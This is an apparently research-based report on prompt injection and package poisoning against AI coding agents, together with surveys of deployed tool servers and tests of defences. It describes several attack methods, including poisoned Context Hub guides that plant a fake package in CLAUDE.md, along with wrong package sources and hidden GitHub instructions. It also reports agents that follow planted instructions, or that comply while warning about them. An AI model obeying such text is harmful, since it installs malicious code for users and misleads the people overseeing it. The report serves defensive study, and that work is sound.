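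A model's ranking can reverse depending on how a study defines a successful attack. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, with an attack success rate of 70.9%, and among the least vulnerable in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, at 3.6%. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful call, whereas the later study required the agent to send the call through a working framework. R1 may have struggled to use the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the models completed tasks without an attack, so their data can't distinguish resistance to attacks from difficulty using the tools.

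An agent's permissions also affect the measured rate of theft. Kao and colleagues' agent could reach a private file and the open internet, and the rate would have been zero if it had lacked either one, even though the model might have been just as likely to follow the harmful instructions. A low rate in a locked-down test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with broader access would behave.

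Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 34.3% of the time in MCPTox and up to 85% of the time with the poisoned READMEs, even though the README experiment defined success more strictly. This comparison is only suggestive because the attacks and harnesses differed. The most obvious difference is that the agent was supposed to follow the README, while the planted text in MCPTox usually belonged to a tool unrelated to the user's request.

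## Experiments with wrong packages, sources and versions

The README files in Kao and colleagues' experiment contained an instruction to send out a private file, which a careful reader could have objected to. A page that names the wrong package, the wrong download source, or a version with a known security flaw contains nothing as conspicuous. It can mislead an agent just by being inaccurate, without any claim to extra authority.

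### An invented package in Context Hub

In March 2026 the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if someone poisoned Context Hub, the community registry that Andrew Ng launched. Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used payment service, and one for Plaid Link, a less common service for connecting bank accounts. Both included, in their installation steps and code samples, a package that did not exist on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The guides also included a request for the agent to record the package as a project requirement in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.

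LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports 240 runs of Claude Code in an isolated container, each with a clean project directory. Shmueli used three of Anthropic's models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, at four levels of reasoning effort. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the package's name.

| Model and guide (40 runs each) | Package in dependency list and code | Package in CLAUDE.md | Warning in the reply |
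| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku added the package to the project in all 80 runs, Sonnet in 35 of 80 and Opus in none. More reasoning helped Sonnet, which added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. More reasoning made no difference to Haiku's code.

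Opus kept the package out of the code but still added it to CLAUDE.md in 15 of 40 Stripe runs. It did so in 1 of 10 runs at the lowest effort level and 14 of 30 at the others, so more reasoning did not prevent it. Opus may have treated the entry as harmless record-keeping, but the next agent to open the project, perhaps a weaker model, would read it as guidance from the project. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, gives a project's AGENTS.md more trust than a web page, so a false claim can gain trust by moving from a fetched page to an instruction file.

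### Why a warning was not a refusal

Sonnet warned about the package in 38 of its 80 runs, and in some of those it added the package anyway. LAP does not report how many runs had both, and the number can't be worked out from the totals of 38 warnings and 35 poisoned projects.

The overlap probably occurs because a warning and a file edit are separate outputs. The agent edits files through tool calls and explains its work in a reply, and an ordinary harness doesn't cancel an edit when the reply expresses doubt. Shmueli had also told the agent to follow the documentation, so an agent with doubts could comply and still mention them. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved similarly in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, where it sometimes identified a prompt injection and then obeyed it.

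Such a warning still has some value, because nobody had installed the package yet and a developer who read the reply could have deleted the package from the list. In an unattended run, though, the next step might install it automatically before anyone reads the warning in the log.

### The conditions of the Context Hub test

The system prompt told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to "follow the setup steps in the documentation". In the Stripe runs, the request also told it to follow the setup steps. In the terms of OpenAI's Spec, the user had delegated authority to the page. This set-up is plausible, since a developer who installs a documentation service may well add a standing instruction to use it. But Shmueli did not run the test without that instruction, so Haiku's 100% is the rate for an agent that had been told to comply.

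Shmueli also develops LAP, as the post discloses. LAP is an open-source rival to Context Hub that compiles documentation from official API specifications and accepts no community contributions. This interest can hardly change the result of a search for an exact name, but it may have affected the presentation. For instance, LAP labels the spread of the poisoned instruction file to other developers as "proven", although nobody had shared the changed file when the runs ended.

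Shmueli served both poisoned guides from a local disk, so neither entered the real registry. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* calls the attack a proof of concept. The test therefore bypassed the maintainers, who would have had to accept the guides. Shmueli argues that they would have done little to stop the attack, because they merged documentation within hours while three security fixes waited without a review, and because contributors could label their own pages as official. That is plausible, but a maintainer might have noticed an unfamiliar payment package. Context Hub had no content filter at the time, about a month after Upstash fixed ContextCrush.

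Shmueli gives no version numbers for the three models, which makes the results hard to compare with later ones. Even Opus, which produced no poisoned code in 80 runs, could have a true rate of almost 4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a page read by thousands of agents would put poisoned code into many projects.

### Twelve projects with bad setup advice

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested a wider range of bad advice on named models, without telling them to obey the documentation. They asked agents to set up a freshly downloaded Python project and check that it worked. In June 2026, they ran nine pairings of harness and model through twelve scenarios, each with something wrong in the project's documentation, configuration or error messages. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. No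 agent raised a false alarm on the harmless control projects.

The table shows the combined results for all nine pairings. One scenario has two rows because Bagmar and Saraf tested it with two kinds of source.

| Problem in the project | Runs in which agents caught it | Range across pairings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 97–100% |
| Misspelling in the dependency file | 270 of 270 | 100% |
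| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 7–100% |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 | 43–100% |
| Different names in two files | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| 377 misspelt names in one file | 44 of 90 | 0–100% |
| Private source that also offers a false update of a common package | 55 of 90 | 0–100% |
| Unknown source on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 0–100% |
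| Unknown source on the internet | 30 of 90 | 0–100% |
| Unknown source named only in the dependency file | 25 of 90 | 0–100% |
| Build file that switches to an unknown source | 30 of 90 | 0–100% |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 | 0% |
| Package recommended by an error message | 90 of 90 | 100% |

Agents almost always caught obvious misspellings, which have worked well on people for years. A missing hyphen fooled them more often, especially in Cursor, which installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. Stronger models were not always safer. In Claude Code, the small Haiku 4.5 caught the altered names in 23 of 30 runs, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 caught them in only 19.

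Agents caught wrong sources far less often, in 157 of 450 runs (35%). Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelt packages, whereas an additional package source is normal in companies that keep internal software on their own servers. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every source attack, and all five pairings that used Claude Code or Copilot CLI caught the false update in every run, so Bagmar and Saraf slightly overstate the result when they say that agents miss source attacks "almost everywhere".

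The pattern also appeared outside Python, in smaller tests with JavaScript and Rust packages. Opus rejected an unknown internet source before any code from it ran, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed from it without comment.

The error-message experiment and agentjacking involved different circumstances, which may explain why their results look inconsistent. In the experiment, the recommended package appeared nowhere in the project's list of dependencies, and the project already contained the module the package was supposed to provide. The agents cited both facts when they refused. In agentjacking, the developer had asked for the errors to be fixed, and the false report looked like Sentry's own guidance. An agent seems to do better when it has a second source for comparison.

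Late warnings were common in these tests too. Agents installed a package with the wrong name in 91 runs and reported the mistake afterwards in 68 of them. A warning after installation is usually too late if the package is malicious, because a Python package can run code while it installs.

### The same model in a different harness

Opus 4.8 caught the unknown source on the same machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 when Bagmar and Saraf gave it an identical project in Copilot CLI. In the runs where it refused, Opus had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that looked for secrets. It was evidently capable of this check but did not always make it.

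Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, caught the unknown internet source in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI and none of 10 in Claude Code. It also caught more of the plausible or well-explained wrong names in Copilot CLI, 55 of 60, compared with 37 of 60 in Claude Code. Copilot tended to rewrite the dependency file first, while Claude Code tended to run the installation command from the README. Bagmar gives a Microsoft address, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, but the results do not consistently favour either product.

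Bagmar and Saraf credit Opus's better result in Claude Code to that harness's approval step, which gives the model time to reason before a command runs. But they ran every test non-interactively, with nobody present to approve commands, so it is unclear how the step could have had this effect. The two harnesses also differ in their standing instructions and tools, so the comparison is good evidence that the harness matters but does not show which part of it is responsible.

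A source on the developer's own machine is also ambiguous, because companies and individuals have good reasons to run local copies of package registries, and an agent could reasonably take the source for one of these. The source on the internet is therefore the fairer test. Bagmar and Saraf also tried their security prompts on the local source but left it out of the reported results because of this ambiguity.

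A model's score in one product is therefore a poor guide to its safety in another. A company that moves its developers to a different coding tool but keeps the same model may change its exposure without knowing it.

### Versions that no agent refused

Bagmar and Saraf tested agents with ten popular packages, each pinned to a version with a published flaw, and checked that all ten would install and load normally. No agent refused a vulnerable version in any of the 270 runs.

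It is debatable whether the agents should have refused. A project may need an old version because its code breaks with the new one, and the flaw may be in a function the project never uses. A sensible assistant would probably install the requested version and say it has a known flaw. Opus 4.8 did this in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings never mentioned the flaw. Bagmar and Saraf count all these runs as failures. They accept, however, that a late warning is more useful here than with a malicious package, because a known flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it.

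Whether an agent mentions a vulnerability depends partly on whether the installer prints a warning. In a further test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 installed 20 vulnerable package versions in each of Python, Rust and JavaScript. The Python and Rust installers printed no warnings, and neither model mentioned a vulnerability. The JavaScript installer, npm, prints a security notice after installation, which Opus passed on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in only one.

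Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, who also install vulnerable versions. They cite an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time and humans 1.64%. That gap is smaller than a score of 0 in 270 might suggest.

### Security prompts and a check before installation

A security prompt helped only with the problem it mentioned. Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific instructions about package names and sources. The models' detection rate for the source named only in the dependency file rose from 0% with no instruction to 33%, 87% and finally 93%, but they never detected a vulnerable version. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions instead, it refused a vulnerable one in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

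These gains may be somewhat inflated. The same three Codex models had caught the source in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment, also without a security prompt, so their true detection rate without one was probably above zero. The most specific prompt also came close to describing the attack, and a developer who already knew that much would hardly need the agent to find it.

Asking for a security review after installation also exposed the problem, but only after the package's code had run. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious test package in all ten runs, and in all ten it recognised the problem when the user casually asked for a review.

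Bagmar and Saraf therefore built an automatic check for Claude Code that examines installation commands before they run. The check is an ordinary program of about 400 lines, so persuasive text on a page cannot make it ignore a rule. It blocks a command and gives the agent the reason if it finds a name that closely resembles a popular package's, a package that is missing from PyPI or less than 30 days old, an unknown source, or a version with a published flaw that a later release has fixed.

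The program caught the problem in 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed only the package recommended by an error message, which was a real package with nothing suspicious about it. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also caught 10 of the 11, missing only the vulnerable version. The two complement each other because the program can look up facts that a model doesn't think to check, and the model can notice when a recommendation makes no sense in context.

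The 10 out of 11 is a generous estimate, because Bagmar and Saraf designed the check with these scenarios in mind. They acknowledge this, and add that the check does not yet cover every way of installing a package. In their test for false alarms, the name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, which is few enough to tolerate, but the test did not include the version check. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that about 155,000 public repositories specify a vulnerable version of one of 20 common Python packages. Someone working on such projects would get frequent warnings from the version check and might switch it off.

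The check would have flagged Shmueli's invented package, which was not on PyPI, but only when somebody tried to install it. *YUL* (2026) describes a check that runs earlier, when the agent writes the dependency list, and blocks outdated versions. Neither check reads CLAUDE.md, where Opus put the package.

### Poisoned reference material for code generation

Two other experiments tested models that write code using a searchable collection of documents or code samples. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) counted an attack as successful if the model's code imported a package of the attacker's choice. Success rates varied widely by model and programming language. For one variant of the plotting library matplotlib, the rate was 68% with GPT-4o-mini, 10% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 50% and 96% of attempts succeeded in Rust, but at most 14% did in JavaScript.

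Misspelt package names were comparatively ineffective, as they were with newer agents. A misspelling of the popular Python package `requests` worked on only one of the six larger models, in one of eight attempts. But a package whose name included the word "malware" got into the code in 20% to 53% of attempts.

Ye and colleagues stress that an attack can succeed when poisoned documents make up only 0.01% of the collection. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because it is measured against documents on every subject. Poisoned documents make up about 3% of those about the targeted library, which is the more relevant figure for a service like Context7, where an agent searches one library at a time. The models tested are also old by now, and they answered in a single step without being able to look anything up.

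*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested the effect of planting code samples with security weaknesses. Planting one altered sample for each of 85 programming tasks introduced the chosen weakness into the model's code in 80% to 93% of cases. Adding security advice to the prompt reduced this to between 40% and 71%. The attack succeeded in only 6 of 50 cases on tasks that the attacker had not anticipated.

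All three were small open models that made mistakes even without an attack. Code Llama produced the weakness in 25 of 85 tasks (29%) when it had only clean samples, and poisoned samples raised that rate to 93%. The results probably exaggerate the danger for today's best agents, which are better at recognising insecure code. This type of attack still matters for documentation because an insecure sample involves no wrong package, so a check at installation would not catch it.

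### Wrong names in genuine documentation

Documentation can send an agent to the wrong package even when nobody has poisoned it. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) reports that an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. It examined llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI models to read, and found that those on 120 sites pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

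The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless test packages under them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more followed, and according to the records, coding agents such as Claude and Codex were involved. Like agentjacking, this was a demonstration on real companies' machines, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything.

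This is a problem for the advice to rely on a vendor's own documentation, because the files were authentic and an agent that verified the publisher would still have installed the wrong package. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth". Vendors could fix much of this by checking that each package and domain in their documentation exists and belongs to the right owner, and by repeating the check when a product is retired.

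### What models get wrong without documentation

An agent that ignores documentation has to rely on its memory, which is often unreliable about library versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to note a version next to each library they used. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one version had a known flaw. Most of the flaws had been public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to choose versions from well before that date, probably because older versions appear in more of the training text.

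The figures apply to cases where a model has to name a version. When Wang and colleagues asked for a separate dependency file instead, the models often left the version open, and the installer would then normally choose the latest one. Also, an attacker can't necessarily exploit a known flaw in the finished program.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with that instruction. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, the same model refused a vulnerable version every time after a similar prompt, but its task was easier. It only had to recognise one bad version it was shown, while Wang and colleagues' models had to recall a safe one.

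Giving the models a list of safe versions worked much better. The share of tasks with a known flaw fell to between 11% and 28%. More code also ran, because many of the old versions no longer installed on a recent version of Python. In a separate benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests for 46% of the tasks, up from 7%. Adding extracts from the libraries' API documentation made little further difference and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

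Documentation helps more with libraries that change quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) found import errors in 84 of 100 generated programs that used fast-changing AI frameworks. They then built a system that finds the relevant documentation, writes the code and checks it. On 300 tasks, it reduced these errors by 38% to 55%, depending on the model.

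They also tested DeepSeek-V3 with one part of the system switched off at a time. Removing the documentation made the most difference, raising the number of errors from 114 to 177 and lowering the share of correct programs from 83% to 75%. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, gained the least from the full system, with correct programs rising from 81% to 85%. Current agents may gain even less on familiar libraries, since they know more and can run their code to find errors.

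Majdoub and colleagues chose frameworks whose interfaces change often, so their results are close to the best case for documentation. Ashik and colleagues also found a large benefit when they tested changes new to the models. An agent may not need documentation for version numbers. A program can compile a list of safe versions from a package registry and a vulnerability database, as Wang and colleagues did, without passing the agent any text that a stranger wrote.

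## Measurements of deployed servers and of injections in the wild

The experiments measured what agents do after they read a harmful page, but the risk also depends on how often they read one. The earlier calculation of expected loss assumed that one fetch in 10,000 returns a harmful page. Researchers have looked for flaws in thousands of tool servers and searched more than a billion web pages for instructions aimed at AI. Most of these surveys count something slightly different from harmful documentation.

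### Surveys of tool servers

The first large survey, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025), analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), the survey found that 7.2% had general vulnerabilities, the kind that any software can have. Li and Gao later examined 67,057 entries in six registries and identified 833 vulnerable servers, or about 1.2% of entries.

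The sixfold difference between the two surveys may partly reflect what they sampled and how they scanned it, rather than safer servers. Registries contain a lot of junk, and another study that Kraishan cites found that more than half the projects on six marketplaces were invalid or of little value. Scanners also differ in what they flag. The samples are not fully independent either, since many researchers draw on the same few sites. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), for example, examined 6,137 server projects, over two-thirds of them from three marketplaces.

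Kraishan's census covered the entire official MCP registry as of August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Kraishan reviewed 294 of the scanner's alerts by hand and judged only 56% of them correct.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Alerts judged correct | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
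| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Requests to unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Possible command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Carelessly stored secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| User's credential passed on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
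| Poisoned tool description | 0% | No alerts to check | None |

The correction lowers the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. It matters most for command injection, where five of every six alerts were wrong. The raw alerts alone would make command injection look more common than passed-on credentials, when it is probably rarer.

Kraishan did not run the servers, so even a correct alert does not show that an attacker could exploit the weakness. Confirmed flaws are much rarer than alerts. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search for "MCP" in the US vulnerability database in February 2026 returned 116 entries, of which only 35 concerned open-source servers. The study's full collection has 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, surely fewer than exist, since it includes only flaws that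 somebody found and reported.

### Tests of live servers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers instead of reading their code. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed that 640 servers were live, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. One let outsiders send commands to a database.

Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard system for controlling access. This could be a serious failing in a server that can run commands or read private records, but it may be a sensible choice for a documentation server such as Microsoft's, whose text is public. Like OX Security's estimate of 200,000 servers and Tenet's count of exposed organisations, the figure measures exposure and does not show that anyone broke in.

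Live servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Any census is therefore out of date within days, and a server could do harm and disappear between two scans.

### Poisoned descriptions and poor ones

Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions, and the paper puts the upper limit at 0.027% of servers. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for those. Because the scanner flagged nothing, its accuracy is also unmeasured, and Kraishan acknowledges that it would miss disguised instructions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes scanners that add a trained classifier and then a language model for uncertain cases, which might catch more.

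The crude poisoning seen in published demonstrations appears to be rare in the official registry. This finding does not cover servers like postmark-mcp, which stole emails through its code despite having a harmless description.

Many tool descriptions are inaccurate or incomplete. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 (32%) gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 (29%) left out what a tool returns. Most of these are honest mistakes, but they can still cause an agent to act wrongly.

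The same study found that agents strongly prefer servers with well-written descriptions. When several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the study's standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An attacker could exploit this preference without planting any instructions, by describing a malicious server more clearly than its honest competitors.

### How often servers change

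Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About half had changed their description, packages or web address, and the median time to the first change among those was less than a day. The registry does not record tool definitions, so its data cannot show whether an author has rewritten the text that the model reads.

The most worrying change was that 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a client cannot tell a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify it of either.

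This gives some support to a selective version of pinning. The host changed in 441 of 37,160 updates, or about one in 84, so a client that asked for fresh approval only for those updates would seldom interrupt users.

A server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings, although the most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%. Context7's trust score also uses stars. A documentation entry is not a server, but the weak correlation is still a reason not to rely heavily on stars.

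### Planted instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387 instructions.

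| Purpose | Instructions | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the AI fail or produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes. Most look like pranks or attempts to keep AI away, but 157 of the disruptive ones tried to get the AI to issue commands, including some that would delete data. Website operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions in the crawl. Only 1.8% came from people posting comments and similar content, which is closer to a stranger slipping text into someone else's documentation.

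Google's threat intelligence team found a similar mixture in the same web archive, with pranks, search manipulation, attempts to deter AI and a few crude attempts at theft. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many cases it found, so the rise could mean a handful of extra pages or hundreds.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses more alarming language in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), describing such attacks as "actively weaponized". In its data, 14.2% of the observed aims were to destroy data, and 9.5% were to get past AI moderation. One page advertising a scam had hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. These percentages come from the company's own telemetry, and the report doesn't give the number of pages examined, so they cannot show how common such pages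 are.

It is also unclear how organised these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates on several websites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. But the most common template just asks for random numbers, and people copying a joke from each other would produce the same pattern.

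### Planted instructions on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* studies text that is closer to documentation. Two researchers at the security company Radware searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI. Two-thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

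Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some side job, and eight to fake its verdict on a contribution. Some were probably researchers' tests, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. The study counted them as attacks anyway because those services can receive real secrets.

The researchers also checked the README files of the two million most-starred projects. They found hidden text for agents in 107 and attacks in four. The four attacks consisted of two texts, each found in two copies of a project. One was an instruction to buy a digital token, added by the project's own lead developer. The other was an instruction for coding agents to download and run a model's entire training process without asking the user to confirm, which may have been a misguided attempt at convenience. Neither was an attempt to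 steal anything. A further 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects contained no attacks.

Automatic classification would have greatly overcounted attacks. A language model labelled 1,019 of the issues, pull requests and comments that reached manual review as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with it on only 32. Searching for suspicious phrases did little better, because people on GitHub often discuss prompt injection. Google had the same problem on the web. Unit 42's article would be hard for any scanner to classify, because it quotes attacks and opens with a notice that AI agents should not follow them.

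### How many attacks worked

These surveys mostly count attempts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the scam advertisement fooled a deployed reviewer. The two academic studies tested the planted texts offline.

When the Radware researchers replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five current models, four never complied. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, complied at least partly with eight (19%). The researchers recorded only each model's first response and gave it imitation tools, so they could not tell whether a real theft would have succeeded. Luna's result is more important than it looks because small models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue.

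Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages with planted instructions, and the models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when the models saw the page's HTML, which contains clues that a passage is hidden. Documentation services often send extracted passages, which probably resemble the plain text more than the HTML. Many of the planted texts were crude, and a serious attacker would write a better one.

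The lack of confirmed successes is weak evidence that there were none. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Some maintainers had closed the issue but left its contents in place, perhaps without seeing the hidden part. People who overlook an attempt could easily overlook a success too, especially one that only copied a credential.

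### Is harmful documentation rare?

Hidden attacks seem to be rare per page. Four in two million READMEs is one in 500,000, a fiftieth of the one in 10,000 in the loss example. At that rate, an agent that read 50 random READMEs a day would encounter an attack about once every 27 years, and a company with 1,000 such agents would encounter one every ten days.

These surveys can't be used to estimate how often documentation fetched through tool servers contains injections. None of them sampled what Context7 or a similar service returns. Nor did they weight pages by how often agents read them, though one poisoned page about a popular library could matter more than thousands that are never opened. The surveys also looked for hidden text or familiar phrases, so the GitHub study would have missed the visible instructions in Kao and colleagues' READMEs, and all of the surveys would have missed a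 page that simply names the wrong package.

Honest errors are probably far more common than attacks. In the scan that Schneier described, about 2% of the websites pointed to an unregistered package or domain. That figure counts whole websites while the README figure counts single files, but this difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The consequences of an error may also be growing. In an analysis cited by Majeed and colleagues, Stein examined 177,436 published tools and found that those that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

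The operators of documentation services are best placed to produce the missing number. They could randomly sample a month's responses, so that popular pages count for more, and check every package, download source and version named in them. This would catch both honest mistakes and planted ones, without anyone having to guess what an attacker's text looks like.

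## Tests of defences

Until operators publish such figures, developers must choose defences without knowing how often they will need them. They can scan a page before the model reads it, label it as untrusted, train the model to resist it, check what the agent does next, or limit what the agent can reach. Almost all tests of these defences use planted instructions. Several of the best defences do nothing about a page that names the wrong package but contains no planted instructions.

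### Filters that read the page first

A filter is a program, often a small AI model, that checks a tool's result before the agent acts on it. It can block suspicious text or warn the agent. Context7 runs one when it indexes documentation, and Anthropic runs filters it calls "prompt injection probes" on tool results in many of its products.

Anthropic measured what the probes add and published the results in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios by letting it practise on earlier Claude models, and then ran it against newer models without retraining, with 200 attempts per scenario.

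| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

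The probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Sonnet 5's rates are too low to show much about the probes' effect. When its reasoning was off, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the probes (0.20%) than without them (0.15%), probably by chance.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. This reasoning applies less to documentation, since coding agents are public products and an attacker could practise on them unseen.

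The main drawback of a filter is false alarms, especially when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one page in 10,000 is poisoned, as in the earlier loss example, 10,000 fetches will produce about 100 false alarms and on average 0.9 correct ones. A harness that blocked every flagged page would mostly block good documentation, and one that asked the user each time would teach the user to click "allow". Setup guides are especially likely to cause false alarms, and several scanners wrongly flagged Kao and colleagues' harmless READMEs.

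A filter for planted instructions does not catch a wrong package name, because the sentence around the name is normal. Catching the error requires a separate lookup in a package registry.

### Marking text as untrusted

A harness can also tell the model which parts of its context came from outside. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft compared three ways to do this. The simplest puts a marker before and after the outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between the markers. The second inserts an unusual character between the words, so that every phrase is marked as outside text. The third encodes the whole text, which the model has to decode as it reads.

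In experiments with GPT models, marking reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on how well the models did their tasks. The exception was encoding, which made weaker models do worse on their tasks because they made mistakes when decoding the text.

The tasks, such as summarising a document, never required a model to follow what it read. An agent does have to follow a setup guide, so any rule against following marked text needs an exception for it. The model is then left to use its judgement, with the mark as a reminder to be careful. Tenet's agents had a similar reminder about tool output and ran the false fix anyway.

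Marking takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if it helps only a little. But it shows the model only where a package name came from, which doesn't establish that the name is right.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can give a model many practice tasks in which a web page or tool result contains a planted instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task instead. This training needs no extra program and doesn't interrupt anyone. Test results have also improved more with this defence than with any other.

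Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection uses 1,804 attacks from its public contests, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are fixed, so the attacker cannot adapt. According to Anthropic, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. Most successes came when the model operated a graphical interface. In coding scenarios, the rate within 15 attempts was 0.3%.

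Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. The coding figure for Fable 5.1 partly describes an older model, because Anthropic left its safety classifiers on and they passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8 in about half of the coding runs. The attack success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

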